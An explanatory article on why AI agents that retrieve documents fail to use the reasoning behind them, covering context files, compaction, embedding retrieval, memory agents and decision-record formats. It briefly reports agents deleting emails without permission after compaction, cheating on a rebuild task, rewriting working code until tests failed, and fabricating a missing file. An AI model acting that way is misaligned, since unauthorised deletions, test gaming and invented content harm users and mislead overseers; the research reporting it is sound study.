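# Why AI agents that retrieve documents do not inherit the reasoning behind them

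## What a document keeps and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or issuing a payment. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task ends. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and do research. They give these agents text that people or earlier agents wrote, such as company policies, project notes, records of decisions and output from earlier sessions. Any such stored product of earlier work is called an artifact.

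Agents often use artifacts badly. They apply policies to the wrong cases, overlook useful notes, redo finished work, and reopen settled debates. Researchers disagree about the cause, and therefore about the remedy. Most of the research dates from 2026, and much of it is in preprints that no journal has yet reviewed.

### Why agents read the same files again and again

Training fixes a language model's parameters, and after that each run is independent of the runs before it, as Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Meets Brain*, their survey of memory in brains and machines. Even within a single task, continuity comes from the software around the model. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) shows how this works by building a small coding agent called Ark. With every request to the model, Ark resends the standing instructions, the task and a list of the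 tools it has already run, with their outputs. Ark does not save this list to disk, so a second run on the same project starts with an empty one.

Commercial products have the same gap and use files to fill it. According to Anthropic's documentation, every session of its coding agent, Claude Code, begins with an empty context window (the text a model can read at one time). The company's engineers called this the core challenge of long-running agents in a post that VentureBeat quoted. In *Memorix*, a preprint about a system for managing stored text, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) sort what agents read into rule files, the agents' own past outputs and external documentation. These texts reach the context window in several ways.

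Some documents reach the agent before it does anything. One example is the context file, a set of instructions for coding agents that developers keep in a project's repository, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The software loads the whole file at the start of a session. Agents differ in which files they load. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenAI's Codex joins every AGENTS.md from the top of the project down to the current folder. Hermes, another of the eleven, stops at the first context file it finds, and blocks an entire file if a scan finds text that resembles an attack.

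An agent sees other texts only if it retrieves them. Claude Code writes notes for itself as it works, but at the start of a session it loads only the first 200 lines, or 25 kilobytes, of an index to those notes, and must then decide whether to open any of them. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives developers a similar memory store for their own agents, a folder of files kept outside the model between sessions. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming, a scheduled process that Anthropic added in May 2026. It reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and curates the notes. An agent may therefore be reading a reworked summary of what happened.

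Software can also search a store for passages that resemble the current request and add the best matches to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Agents also open the patches, logs and reports of earlier sessions with the same tools they use for any other file. When a session outgrows the context window, the software may replace the history with a summary, a step known as compaction, and the agent continues from there. Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk after compaction, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation may be lost.

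Whether an agent follows a written rule can depend on how the rule is delivered. Zhang and colleagues set nine tasks, each of which depended on one written rule, and ran each task four times per delivery method. With the rules in a file named CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed them in 32 of 36 runs. With the same rules in a file named AGENTS.md, which Claude Code did not load, it followed them in 14 of 36, and some of those 14 runs were on tasks where a model did the right thing without seeing any rules. The test is small, and this particular problem may have been fixed, since Claude Code now reads AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md, according to Anthropic's documentation.

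Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey, write the whole arrangement as a formula. The agent's action at step t is

aₜ = π(oₜ, mₜ, Q)

where oₜ is what the agent observes, Q is the task, mₜ is whatever part of the memory store retrieval has delivered, and π is the rule, in practice the model, that turns these into an action. A past decision can influence aₜ only through mₜ, unless the agent happens to rediscover it by observation. The store is itself a selection, since the step that fills it extracts what looks useful and lets the rest go. So the thinking behind a decision has to pass two filters before it can affect a later action: someone has to write it down, and something has to bring it back.

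### A refund rule and its reasons

A document can leave out the reasons for a rule and the alternatives that were rejected. Suppose an online shop gives its customer-service agent a policy that contains the line "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval." The shop adopted the rule because its payment provider could not reverse a completed refund and because fraud was concentrated in large refunds. Its managers had also considered holding every refund for two days, but they rejected the idea because it would have delayed payment to the many honest customers with small claims.

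The policy contains only the instruction, which is to get approval for refunds above $200. It leaves out the goal, which is to stop the shop from losing money it cannot recover. It also leaves out the premises, meaning the facts or assumptions that must hold for the rule to stand. Here, the premises are that refunds are irreversible and that fraudsters target large ones. The two-day hold, a rejected alternative, is missing too. The goal, the premises, the rejected alternative and the trade-offs between the options make up the rationale, and an agent can reproduce the policy word for word without having any of it.

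A customer claims $300 for one damaged order. The agent issues two refunds of $150, each under the limit, and no manager sees either. The wording doesn't forbid this. The managers were concerned with the total refunded on a single claim, but the agent checked the size of each payment.

A year later the provider makes refunds reversible, but the agent still sends every large refund to a manager. This isn't clearly a mistake. Only one of the rule's two premises has become false, and the shop might reasonably keep the rule, raise the limit or drop the approval step. It would hardly want its agent to repeal policies unasked. But customers now wait for an approval that has lost its main justification, and nobody reconsiders the rule because nothing in the policy visibly connects it to the provider's terms.

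*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, a preprint by Xu and Wu (2026), measured a failure similar to this second one. It tested Claude Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, on 40 small Python projects. In each project, the context file prescribed a convention that had been right when the file was written, but the existing code now followed another. For instance, the file might call for the print command where every module used a logging library. When the agents added a feature to each project, they followed the stale file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mostly followed the file even though it pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs. In a quarter of its 80 runs, Codex CLI changed existing code that already worked so that it followed the file, and 17 of these 20 runs ended with the project failing its own tests.

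Xu and Wu attribute part of the behaviour to grammar. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but it describes the code as it was when someone wrote the line. When the code changes, the description becomes false while the wording of the command stays the same. They attribute the rest to rank, because the software gives the model the file as an instruction and the code as the output of a tool, and developers train models to put instructions first. The refund rule is also phrased as a command and contains an unstated description, in this case of the provider's terms, which is even harder to notice. A coding agent can at least look at the code, but the shop's agent would have to know that the provider's terms mattered before it had any reason to check them.

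The study does not show that the agents lacked reasons, though. One added instruction, to prefer the existing code where it disagreed with the documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. The instruction gave no rationale for any convention, only a rule about which source to follow, and Xu and Wu had made sure that the file was always outdated in these projects.

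### How the reasons drop out

Writers leave out their reasons because a policy has to be short and a finished document presents the result. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers turn months of branching work into a linear account for a scientific article, discarding failed experiments and rejected hypotheses. They call this loss a "Storytelling Tax". They also checked 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. That figure mostly reflects missing technical details, such as parameter settings, so it is evidence that documents omit what a later worker needs, but only indirect evidence that they omit reasons.

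Agents can also lose reasons through compaction, when they compress their own observations into a summary. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that inspects several files, concludes that one function is causing a test to fail, and keeps only that conclusion. When a later check contradicts it, the agent can no longer tell which observations supported the conclusion or which discarded hypothesis to reconsider. This can happen even if the summary was correct when the agent wrote it.

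Sometimes the software removes the reasons by design. Claude Code strips certain comments from a CLAUDE.md file before passing the file to the model, and Anthropic recommends using them for notes to human maintainers because they take up no room in the context window. If a developer explains a rule in such a comment, only colleagues can read the explanation there. Practice seems unsettled even within Anthropic, since when Claude Code proposes cuts to an overlong CLAUDE.md, it keeps the rationale and removes what the agent could work out from the code.

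A system can keep the rationale for a decision without keeping everything the model generated on the way to it. *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) separates how a model reasoned in a session from what the system maintains afterwards. The reasoning can stay private and partial, but the maintained artifact has to be fit for others to review and use. It can include assumptions, criteria and unresolved tensions. Two more sentences in the policy would have been enough to record both premises behind the refund rule.

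### Four conditions for a useful record

Whether those two sentences would have helped is a separate matter. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a preprint from October, sets out four conditions that a stored record must meet in turn:

- Preservation: the record is still in the store.
- Access: it reaches the agent's context when the agent has to decide.
- Utilization: the agent takes it into account in its reasoning, which can include limiting it to the cases it fits or rejecting it on better evidence.
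- Behavioral effect: the agent does better on the task than it would have done without the record.

To measure the last of these, the preprint compares the performance (P) of an agent that has its accumulated memory with that of an otherwise identical agent after a reset, on the same task: ΔPₜ = P_stateful(t) − P_reset(t). If the difference is zero, the memory has contributed nothing, even if the agent can recite all of it. The preprint also proposes a "weakest-gate hypothesis" that the least reliable of the four steps limits the result, so improving an earlier step may achieve little. For example, a larger store preserves more records but can make access worse, because more records compete for retrieval.

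The split refund fails at utilization. The rule was in the policy, the policy was in the context window, and the agent did consult it when it compared $150 with $200. It misjudged the rule's scope. The outdated approval step fails at behavioral effect, because the agent retrieves the rule and applies it just as the shop wrote it, and the shop gains little or nothing by it. (Had news of the provider's change been in the context window as well, this too would be a failure of utilization, since the agent would have had evidence against the rule and ignored it.)

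These placements depend on treating the policy sentence as the record. If the record is instead the rationale, both become failures of preservation, because nobody stored the goal or the premises. The October preprint allows for this reading, since it warns that compression can remove the conditions an agent needs to judge whether a memory still applies. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, also attributes many failures of long-running agents to systems that stored plenty of material but kept the wrong material, could not retrieve the right material, or treated stale material as current. Much of the disagreement about agents and documents starts with the choice of what to count as missing.

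### Five explanations

Researchers and engineers have offered five main accounts of why agents that read a document fail to act on the thinking behind it.

- The right text exists, but it does not reach the agent at the moment of decision.
- Nobody wrote the reasons down, for example in a decision record (a short document that gives a decision, its context, the alternatives and the consequences), so perfect delivery would still bring only the instruction.
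- Stores hold conclusions without dependency links, pointers from each conclusion to the premises it rests on, and so a change in a premise leaves the conclusion standing.
- Understanding is an ability that an agent has to build through work or acquire in training, and looking up a text cannot supply it.
- Agents need short rules and automatic checks, such as a payment system that adds up all refunds on one claim, more than they need reasons.

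More than one of these explanations can be true of the same failure, but they justify different spending, and they differ on four questions that experiments can address. Do agents go wrong before or after they read the text? Do they work better when given the reasons behind it? Can people or agents write reasons down without losing the real ones or inventing others? Do stored reasons make it possible to tell which rules are out of date when the world changes?

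## First view: the right text does not reach the agent at the right time

Suppose the shop's managers did write down their reasons. The minutes of the meeting where they adopted the refund rule give both of its premises and the case against the two-day hold, and the minutes are stored with the policy. An agent that read them would have a good chance of noticing that two $150 refunds on one claim defeat the rule's purpose, but it never opens them because nothing in the customer's request leads it to them.

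On the delivery view, in most failures the text exists and the model could use it, so the fault must lie in whatever selects the text and puts it in the context window. The simplest case is the small test by Zhang and colleagues, in which Claude Code followed rules in a file it loaded and mostly missed the same rules in a file it did not load. The view also has practical appeal because, if it is right, engineers can fix the problem without retraining the model or persuading anyone to write more.

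### How similarity search picks passages

Most retrieval systems prepare the store in advance. Software splits each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects should get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes these vectors once and reuses them for every request, an arrangement that Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, call a frozen index. When a request arrives, a query encoder (often the same model) turns it into a vector q. The software then compares q with the vector d of each passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

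cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions count. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The system returns the k passages with the highest scores, and the agent sees none of the others unless it searches again.

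Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which has a plain meaning. Suppose a vector had only two, the first high for text about customers' refund requests and the second high for text about payment risk. The request "refund $300 for a damaged order" gets the vector (4, 1), and the store holds four passages.

| Passage | Vector | Cosine with the request | Returned if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
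| "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval." | (4, 2) | 0.98 | yes |
| Policy on damaged goods | (3, 0) | 0.97 | yes |
| Guide to the refund tool | (3, 2) | 0.94 | yes |
| Minutes explaining the $200 rule | (1, 4) | 0.47 | no |

The minutes score (4×1 + 1×4) / (√17 × √17) = 8/17, or about 0.47. They explain the passage that came first, but they come last because they are about a payment provider and fraud, while the request is about a refund and a damaged order. Setting k to 4 would solve the problem here, but in a real store, hundreds of passages about refunds might score between 0.47 and 0.94, and every extra passage takes up room in the context window.

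Retrieval also depends on how the software splits the minutes. If the minutes cover ten topics and the software keeps them as one passage, a single vector has to represent all ten. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), a paper on searching text and images together, describes the general problem that a single-vector score can reflect overall relatedness but miss a detail in one small part of the document. If the software instead cuts the minutes into short pieces, it may separate the decision from the sentence that explains it.

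### How many combinations can vectors return?

The shop's agent would ideally get the rule, the minutes and the provider's current terms together. For that to happen, some query vector has to score higher with those passages than with anything else in the store. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked what it would take to make this possible for every combination that someone might need. Let the store hold n passages, and require that every set of k passages can beat all the rest by a score gap of at least 2γ. Then d, the number of numbers in each vector, must satisfy

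d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k passages. The proof is a packing argument. Each set needs its own query vector, the required gap forces these query vectors apart, and only so many well-separated vectors fit into d dimensions. With γ = 0.1 and a million passages, sets of 100 need at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096. For sets of three, however, the formula gives only 17, so this bound is no obstacle to the shop's agent.

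Actual models do much worse than the bound allows. Weller and colleagues built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short profiles that list things a person likes. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one thing, and exactly two profiles are correct. The single-vector models they tested struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. In a version with only 46 profiles, the best embedding model still found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model from Google, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them together with the 46 profiles in its input. The task is artificial, but the contrast is what one would expect on the delivery view, since the model that read the text succeeded and the search failed.

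Later papers dispute the cause of these failures, though not the scores. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) argues that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. On 20 datasets, Wikum and colleagues kept the passage vectors fixed and calculated a vector for each query that would rank the correct passages as high as possible. Searches with these vectors found over 95% of the correct passages on nearly every dataset, while searches with vectors from trained query encoders rarely found more than 50% and often found less than 25%. On LIMIT, one encoder learned its training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for new queries, even though they came from the same 46 profiles.

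So a search could usually find the passages, but the query encoder points it in the wrong direction. This is better for the delivery view than a geometric limit would be, because developers can change the search method. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, came close to a perfect score on LIMIT, though its score on the small version fell by more than 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the liked items with synonyms. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, a multi-vector model, which keeps separate vectors for the parts of a text and matches them individually, found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new queries. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some ranking tasks, single vectors must be exponentially large while multi-vector embeddings can stay a manageable size.

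### Passages that only reasoning can find

The minutes are relevant to the refund request only through an argument that leads from irreversible refunds to the total paid on a claim, and the wording of the request doesn't hint at that argument. *BRIGHT*, a benchmark of 12 datasets, tests this kind of search. One task gives the system a programming problem and asks for others that can be solved with the same technique, even if their stories are very different. When BRIGHT came out, the embedding model that led a general leaderboard with a score of 59.0 scored 18.3 on BRIGHT.

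The score is nDCG@10, multiplied by 100. *DecisionRank* (2026) defines nDCG@10 as the total credit for relevant documents among the first ten results, divided by the total for an ideal ranking. Each relevant document's credit is divided by log₂(rank + 1), so one in first place earns full credit, one in third place half, and one in tenth place about 29%.

In 2026 specialised systems do better, but they still miss a lot. On BRIGHT's original queries, *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists a score of 14.5 for BM25 and 28.9 for DIVER, a retriever designed for this kind of search. Reasoning about the query helps. According to *Learning When to Think* (2026), DIVER reached 32.1 when GPT-4 first expanded the query, and AURA, which reasons inside the retrieval model, reached 34.7. Agents that search repeatedly and rank what they find may do better still.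 *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reports 53.36 for one such agent, but this is apparently an average over only four of the 12 datasets, so it can't be compared with AURA's score.

These gains support the delivery view, but to find the minutes, the shop's agent would first have to ask whether refunds are reversible or why the limit exists. Asking either question is already part of the thinking that the minutes were meant to save it.

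### Instructions that vanish during a task

Compaction can also remove text that an agent has already received. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model has to write its summary before the next request shows which details the agent will need. A later compaction starts from that summary, so it can lose more detail but cannot restore any. According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), the details most at risk include exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules.

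In the preprint *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still follows a standing instruction after its history is compacted. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest deletions, and told it not to act until they said so. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read), the software compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" restarted the work. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction.

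The researchers then repeated the second half of the experiment, this time restating the instruction in the first message after compaction. The number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the damage, but not all of it, since the agent had the instruction in view in those 13 sessions. A later section covers whether agents go wrong before or after they read a text.

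Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 such instructions into long chat, tool-use and research histories. The summaries kept 17% of them on average, but the rate varied widely. Crude truncation kept almost nothing, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Instructions about how to carry out a task survived least often.

Frontier models show the same pattern. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, which appeared only in the first message. On average, about one of the three rules was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, even though the software's instructions explicitly required summaries to keep the user's constraints. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex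 omitting 2.73. The cheating began before the first summary, so the lost rules did not cause it.

Task scores can hide this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same however early the software compacted their histories. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because agents can reread their work on disk, whereas the rules exist nowhere else once a summary omits them. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions on how to work and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone. Saving the whole history to a file that the agent could open later did not improve scores. The agents may have had little need for it in those tasks, but the result does not support the idea that keeping everything is enough.

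Compaction does lower scores when the work depends on the history. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) uses only tasks that a model had completed without compaction. With compaction, agents completed 68.5% of them using the best summarizing model and 56.7% on average across models. Chance may account for some of the drop, since a model that solves a task once will not always solve it again. The individual cases are more informative than the scores. Agents reopened options they had already ruled out, or treated unfinished questions as closed, because a summary had kept a fact but changed its status.

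There is a simple remedy for plain instructions. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and list any standing instructions, and the software attached that list to every summary. The list kept more than 90% of the instructions. On a test with two possible answers, where guessing gives 50%, agents' compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%, within 2.2 points of the result when the researchers inserted the instruction just before the question. The 13 sessions with deletions suggest that choosing the right answer is easier than holding back from an action. Even so, this is probably the best single result for the delivery view, because only the delivery changed.

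### A second agent that decides when to remind the first

Attaching every instruction to every summary works while the list is short. But over a long task an agent also accumulates file locations, failed attempts and half-finished plans, most of which are irrelevant to any given step. In July 2026, researchers at Meta proposed having a second agent select the relevant information (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Remember When It Matters*, preprint). They start from a failure they call "behavioral state decay", in which information that should shape an agent's next action stops doing so. For example, an agent may identify a requirement and later violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or see a command fail and then try a nearly identical one. The information may have dropped out of the context window, or it may still be there without affecting what the agent does.

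This design leaves the agent doing the task, the action agent, unchanged. A separate memory agent watches it and maintains a memory bank with a status field and two sets of entries. The status field tracks progress and open risks, and the action agent never sees it. Knowledge entries hold facts that should stay true throughout the task, such as requirements and file paths. Procedural entries record what the action agent tried and how it turned out, including failed commands and hypotheses it ruled out. The memory agent can add or delete entries only through fixed commands, so it cannot rewrite the whole bank as a new summary each time.

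At each step the memory agent makes two decisions. It first updates the bank and then chooses whether to intervene:

Bₜ ~ π_edit(x, wₜ, Bₜ₋₁)

iₜ ~ π_intervene(x, wₜ, Bₜ)

Here x is the task, wₜ is a window of recent messages (eight in the experiments), Bₜ is the updated bank, and the two π terms are the memory agent's policies for editing and intervening. The result iₜ is either a short reminder, which the software adds to the action agent's next input, or nothing. Sending nothing is an explicit option because needless reminders take time and can distract. In the formula from Hu and colleagues, the memory agent chooses mₜ and may leave it empty.

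In one test case, an airline customer claimed Gold status, but the booking system listed him as a regular member. The action agent, working without the memory agent, paid compensation based on his claim. When the memory agent was added, it reminded the action agent to rely on verified records.

Wu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent and tested the design on two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks that an agent must complete on the command line. In τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company under a written company policy. The figures are the share of tasks that the action agent completed in a single attempt.

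| Benchmark | Action agent | Alone | With memory agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (85 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| τ²-bench (278 tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| τ²-bench (278 tasks) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.2% | 68.7% |

Sonnet's gains could come from better reminders, help from a stronger model, or both. On τ²-bench, Opus working alone still beat Sonnet with Opus as its memory. Having Opus assist Opus is the cleaner test, and it produces small gains. On Terminal-Bench, the difference is two tasks out of 85.

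Wu and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by removing them one at a time, with Sonnet on τ²-bench. Showing Sonnet the whole memory bank at every step gave 58.6%, better than no memory but below the full system's 61.2% in this comparison. Forcing the memory agent to send a reminder at every step gave 61.5%. Removing the bank, so that Opus commented only on recent messages, gave 60.8%, as did Mem0, a commercial memory system that retrieves stored records by search. The researchers prefer the full design because it improved results in all three businesses, while the version without a bank did worse than no memory on airline tasks. But the scores from 60.8% to 61.5% differ by at most two of the 278 tasks, and the full system's own score differs by two tasks between this comparison and the main results. The experiment supports choosing what to show over showing everything, but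 it does not establish that staying silent or keeping a bank helps.

Timing a reminder also seems to be a skill. Without special training, a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, made a different action agent slightly worse on a set of command-line tasks when it served as the memory agent. After training, it raised the same agent's score on Terminal-Bench from 37.6% to 41.1%. *Reasoning with Memory* (Man, Tal and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in question answering. The researchers trained only a small model that filters and updates the retrieved material between steps, leaving the search system and the answering model unchanged. Accuracy on questions that require several searches averaged 58.0%, 8.6 points above the best earlier system with a memory.

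### What the delivery view predicts

If delivery is the main problem, an agent that gets the right passage when it makes a decision should do almost as well as one that never lost it. Better search and better-timed reminders should then close most of the performance gap without changes to the documents or the model.

The prediction holds up well for short, explicit instructions, as the list attached to each summary shows, but the evidence is weaker for whole tasks. Sonnet alone failed 125 of the 278 tasks in τ²-bench, and the memory agent reduced that number by 19, or about 15%. This is far from most of the gap, but it isn't a fair measure of the gap because agents also fail tasks for reasons unrelated to lost text. A fairer test would count only the failures in which a stored passage would have changed the outcome, and then deliver that passage.

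The shop could run such a test on the split refund by placing the minutes beside the rule and checking whether the agent still issues two payments. This is possible only because someone took minutes in this version of the story.

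## Second view: the reasons were never written down

Suppose nobody took minutes. The managers met, rejected the two-day hold, chose the approval step and sent one sentence to whoever maintained the policy. Neither a better query encoder nor a well-timed reminder can help the shop's agent, because retrieval can only return what someone has put in the document store, and this one has no passage about fraud or the provider's terms.

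An agent that tries to work out the reasons can see only the option that was chosen. Naver Labs Europe's *Design Space Analysis*, the page of a research project that began in 1988, points out that a finished design contains its designers' decisions but none of the reasoning behind them. If the shop later asks its agent for ways to reduce fraud, the agent may well propose the two-day hold, and the managers will have the same discussion again.

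Agents also don't reliably stop when they lack information they need. In one test in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), a preprint, researchers withheld every fact a coding task required and ran four of Anthropic's models in Claude Code, eight times each. Opus stopped and reported the missing file in all eight runs, and Fable stopped in six. Sonnet stopped in only two and Haiku in one, and in three runs Haiku made up the missing file. A missing reason is probably harder to notice than a missing file, because a rule like "Refunds above $200 need a manager's approval" looks complete without the reason for it.

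### Issues, options and criteria

People tried to record reasons long before AI agents existed. In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed issue-based information systems, or IBIS. According to their abstract, which appears in the CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*, they wanted to support the planning of political decisions. IBIS is a method of keeping notes in which each question under debate is an issue, each proposed answer is a position, and arguments support or oppose the positions. The choice among the positions is the issue's resolution.

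For the shop, the issue would be how to limit losses from fraudulent refunds. The positions would be the approval step and the two-day hold, and one argument against the hold would be that it delays payment to honest customers. An agent with these notes would at least know that the managers considered the hold and why they rejected it.

Governments and international bodies, including the United Nations and the West German parliament, tried IBIS during the 1970s. *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (Fischer, Lemke and colleagues, 1991) reports that none of the systems got past the pilot stage. It traces part of the trouble to two omissions: IBIS had no link to show that the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another, and it left out questions that nobody debates. The shop's managers, for example, never argued about whether the provider could reverse a refund, because they could look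 it up. That question would not become an issue in IBIS, even though the decision rests on the answer. A later variant, Procedural Hierarchy of Issues, counts every design question as an issue, debated or not. Keeping such notes still took a lot of work, which a later section discusses.

Design space analysis, the project Naver Labs Europe describes, uses questions, options and criteria (QOC). A criterion is a reason for or against an option, and a designer can test several options against the same criterion. If the shop's managers also cared about their own time, their analysis might look like this.

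| Option | Prevents losses from fraud | Pays small claims quickly | Saves managers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's approval above $200 | for | for | against |
| Two-day hold on every refund | for | against | for |

The table shows that the managers gave up some of their own time so that customers with small claims would get their money sooner.

### Architecture decision records

Michael Nygard introduced a plainer format, the architecture decision record (ADR), in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post on the blog of the software company Cognitect. He was concerned that developers who join a project and find a decision they don't understand can either accept it blindly, even if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly and perhaps damage something they didn't know it protected. The shop's agent blindly accepts a decision when it keeps sending large refunds to a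 manager after the provider has changed its terms.

An ADR covers one decision in a page or two of text, which the team keeps with the code. It has five parts:

- a title;
- the context, meaning the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language;
- the decision itself;
- its status, such as proposed, accepted or superseded;
- the consequences, including the bad ones.

If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links it to the replacement. A later reader can then see that the team once thought otherwise.

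Nygard's template has no separate section for rejected alternatives, so the two-day hold would appear only if the author thought to mention it. In *Architecture Decision Record*, Fowler (2026) recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons. Fowler also suggests recording how confident the team was and which changes in circumstances should make it reconsider. The shop would list a change in the provider's terms.

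*Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (Barba, 2026) proposes keeping such records so that coding agents don't reopen settled questions. In its example from scientific software, large simulations were running short of memory, so the record requires a compressed format for storing matrices. It also lists three rejected alternatives: one made calculations slower, another needed too much memory, and the third would have added a complicated software dependency. Without the record, an agent couldn't tell whether anyone had chosen the format deliberately, and might switch to ordinary storage and run into the memory problem again.

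Nygard offered only early impressions as evidence that the format works. Six to ten developers had joined projects with ADRs over about three months, and all of them said they appreciated the context.

### Intent debt

In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, gives the name "intent debt" to the lack of any written account of the goals, constraints and rationale that should guide a system. The term builds on technical debt, which means shortcuts in code that make later changes harder. Storey also describes cognitive debt, the loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Storey locates technical debt in code, cognitive debt in people and intent debt in artifacts.

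At the shop, technical debt might be a refund tool so tangled that nobody dares to change it. Cognitive debt would mean that no manager could still explain the $200 limit. On the day after the meeting, every manager remembers the reasons for the limit, so the shop has no cognitive debt about it. But the shop already has intent debt, because no document gives those reasons. A new employee could ask a manager, while the agent has only the documents unless someone gives it a way to ask.

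The debts also differ in how easily teams can repair them. Developers can clean up bad code later because the code is still there. Storey recommends recording intent when the team makes a decision, because recovering it later can be difficult and sometimes impossible. Osmani (2026), in *The Intent Debt*, goes further and calls intent debt the one kind of debt that agents can't reduce for their users.

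Storey acknowledges that some practitioners see little point in recording how a team reached a decision, because they think a later team can reconstruct whatever it needs. An agent could reconstruct some of the reasons for the refund rule. If it found the provider's old terms, it might guess why irreversible refunds worried the managers, but nothing it could read would show that they had considered a two-day hold.

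Storey supports the framework with cases and doesn't measure how often missing reasons cause agents to fail. In the main case, a team of students built a product quickly, but by week eight of the course, simple changes were breaking it in unexpected places. None of them could explain the earlier design decisions. They had lost their shared understanding and had not written the reasons down, so the case can't show how much a written record alone would have helped.

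Written records can also fall behind the code. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes an evening of AI-assisted work that produced more than 20 saved changes to a program. An AI audit the next day found that one new design decision contradicted an ADR that the project still listed as accepted.

### Reasons inside the commit message

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026), a preprint from March, tries to keep reasons with code by storing them in the code's own history. Most software projects track this history with a program called Git, in which each saved change, or commit, has a message and a diff showing the lines that changed. When an agent writes the message, it typically summarises the diff, which the reader can already see. The alternatives, constraints and known weaknesses are lost, and Stetsenko calls this lost context the "decision shadow".

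Under the Lore protocol, the author gives the reason for a change in the first line of the message, then adds a short explanation and a set of labelled fields that software can search. Stetsenko's example is a program that logged people out during long operations. The login service returned inconsistent error codes when a user's token, a temporary proof of login, expired. The author therefore made the program renew the login after any error code from 400 to 499.

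| Field | What it stores | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Rules that shaped the decision and may still apply | The login service offers no way to inspect a token |
| Rejected | Alternatives, with the reason for dismissing each | Tokens that last 24 hours (against security policy); renewal on a timer (timing conflicts) |
| Confidence | The author's own rating: low, medium or high | High |
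| Directive | Instructions for whoever changes the code next | Keep the error handling broad unless you have checked how the login service behaves |
| Not-tested | What the author did not check, and why | Behaviour when the login service takes more than 500 milliseconds to start |

Other fields cover how much damage a mistake could do, how easily the team could undo the change, what the author tested and which other commits are related. All of them are optional. The directive is probably the most useful entry here, because catching every error in the range looks like careless programming. An agent asked to tidy the code might narrow the error handling and bring the logouts back.

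An agent learns from a configuration file, or from the fields in the Git history, that a project uses Lore. Before it edits a file, it runs `lore context` with the file's path to get the decisions recorded for that file. It can then skip the approaches that earlier authors rejected. Another command, `lore stale`, lists constraints that may be out of date. When the agent finishes, it writes its own commit message in the same format. It needs no special training, only the ability to run commands and read the results.

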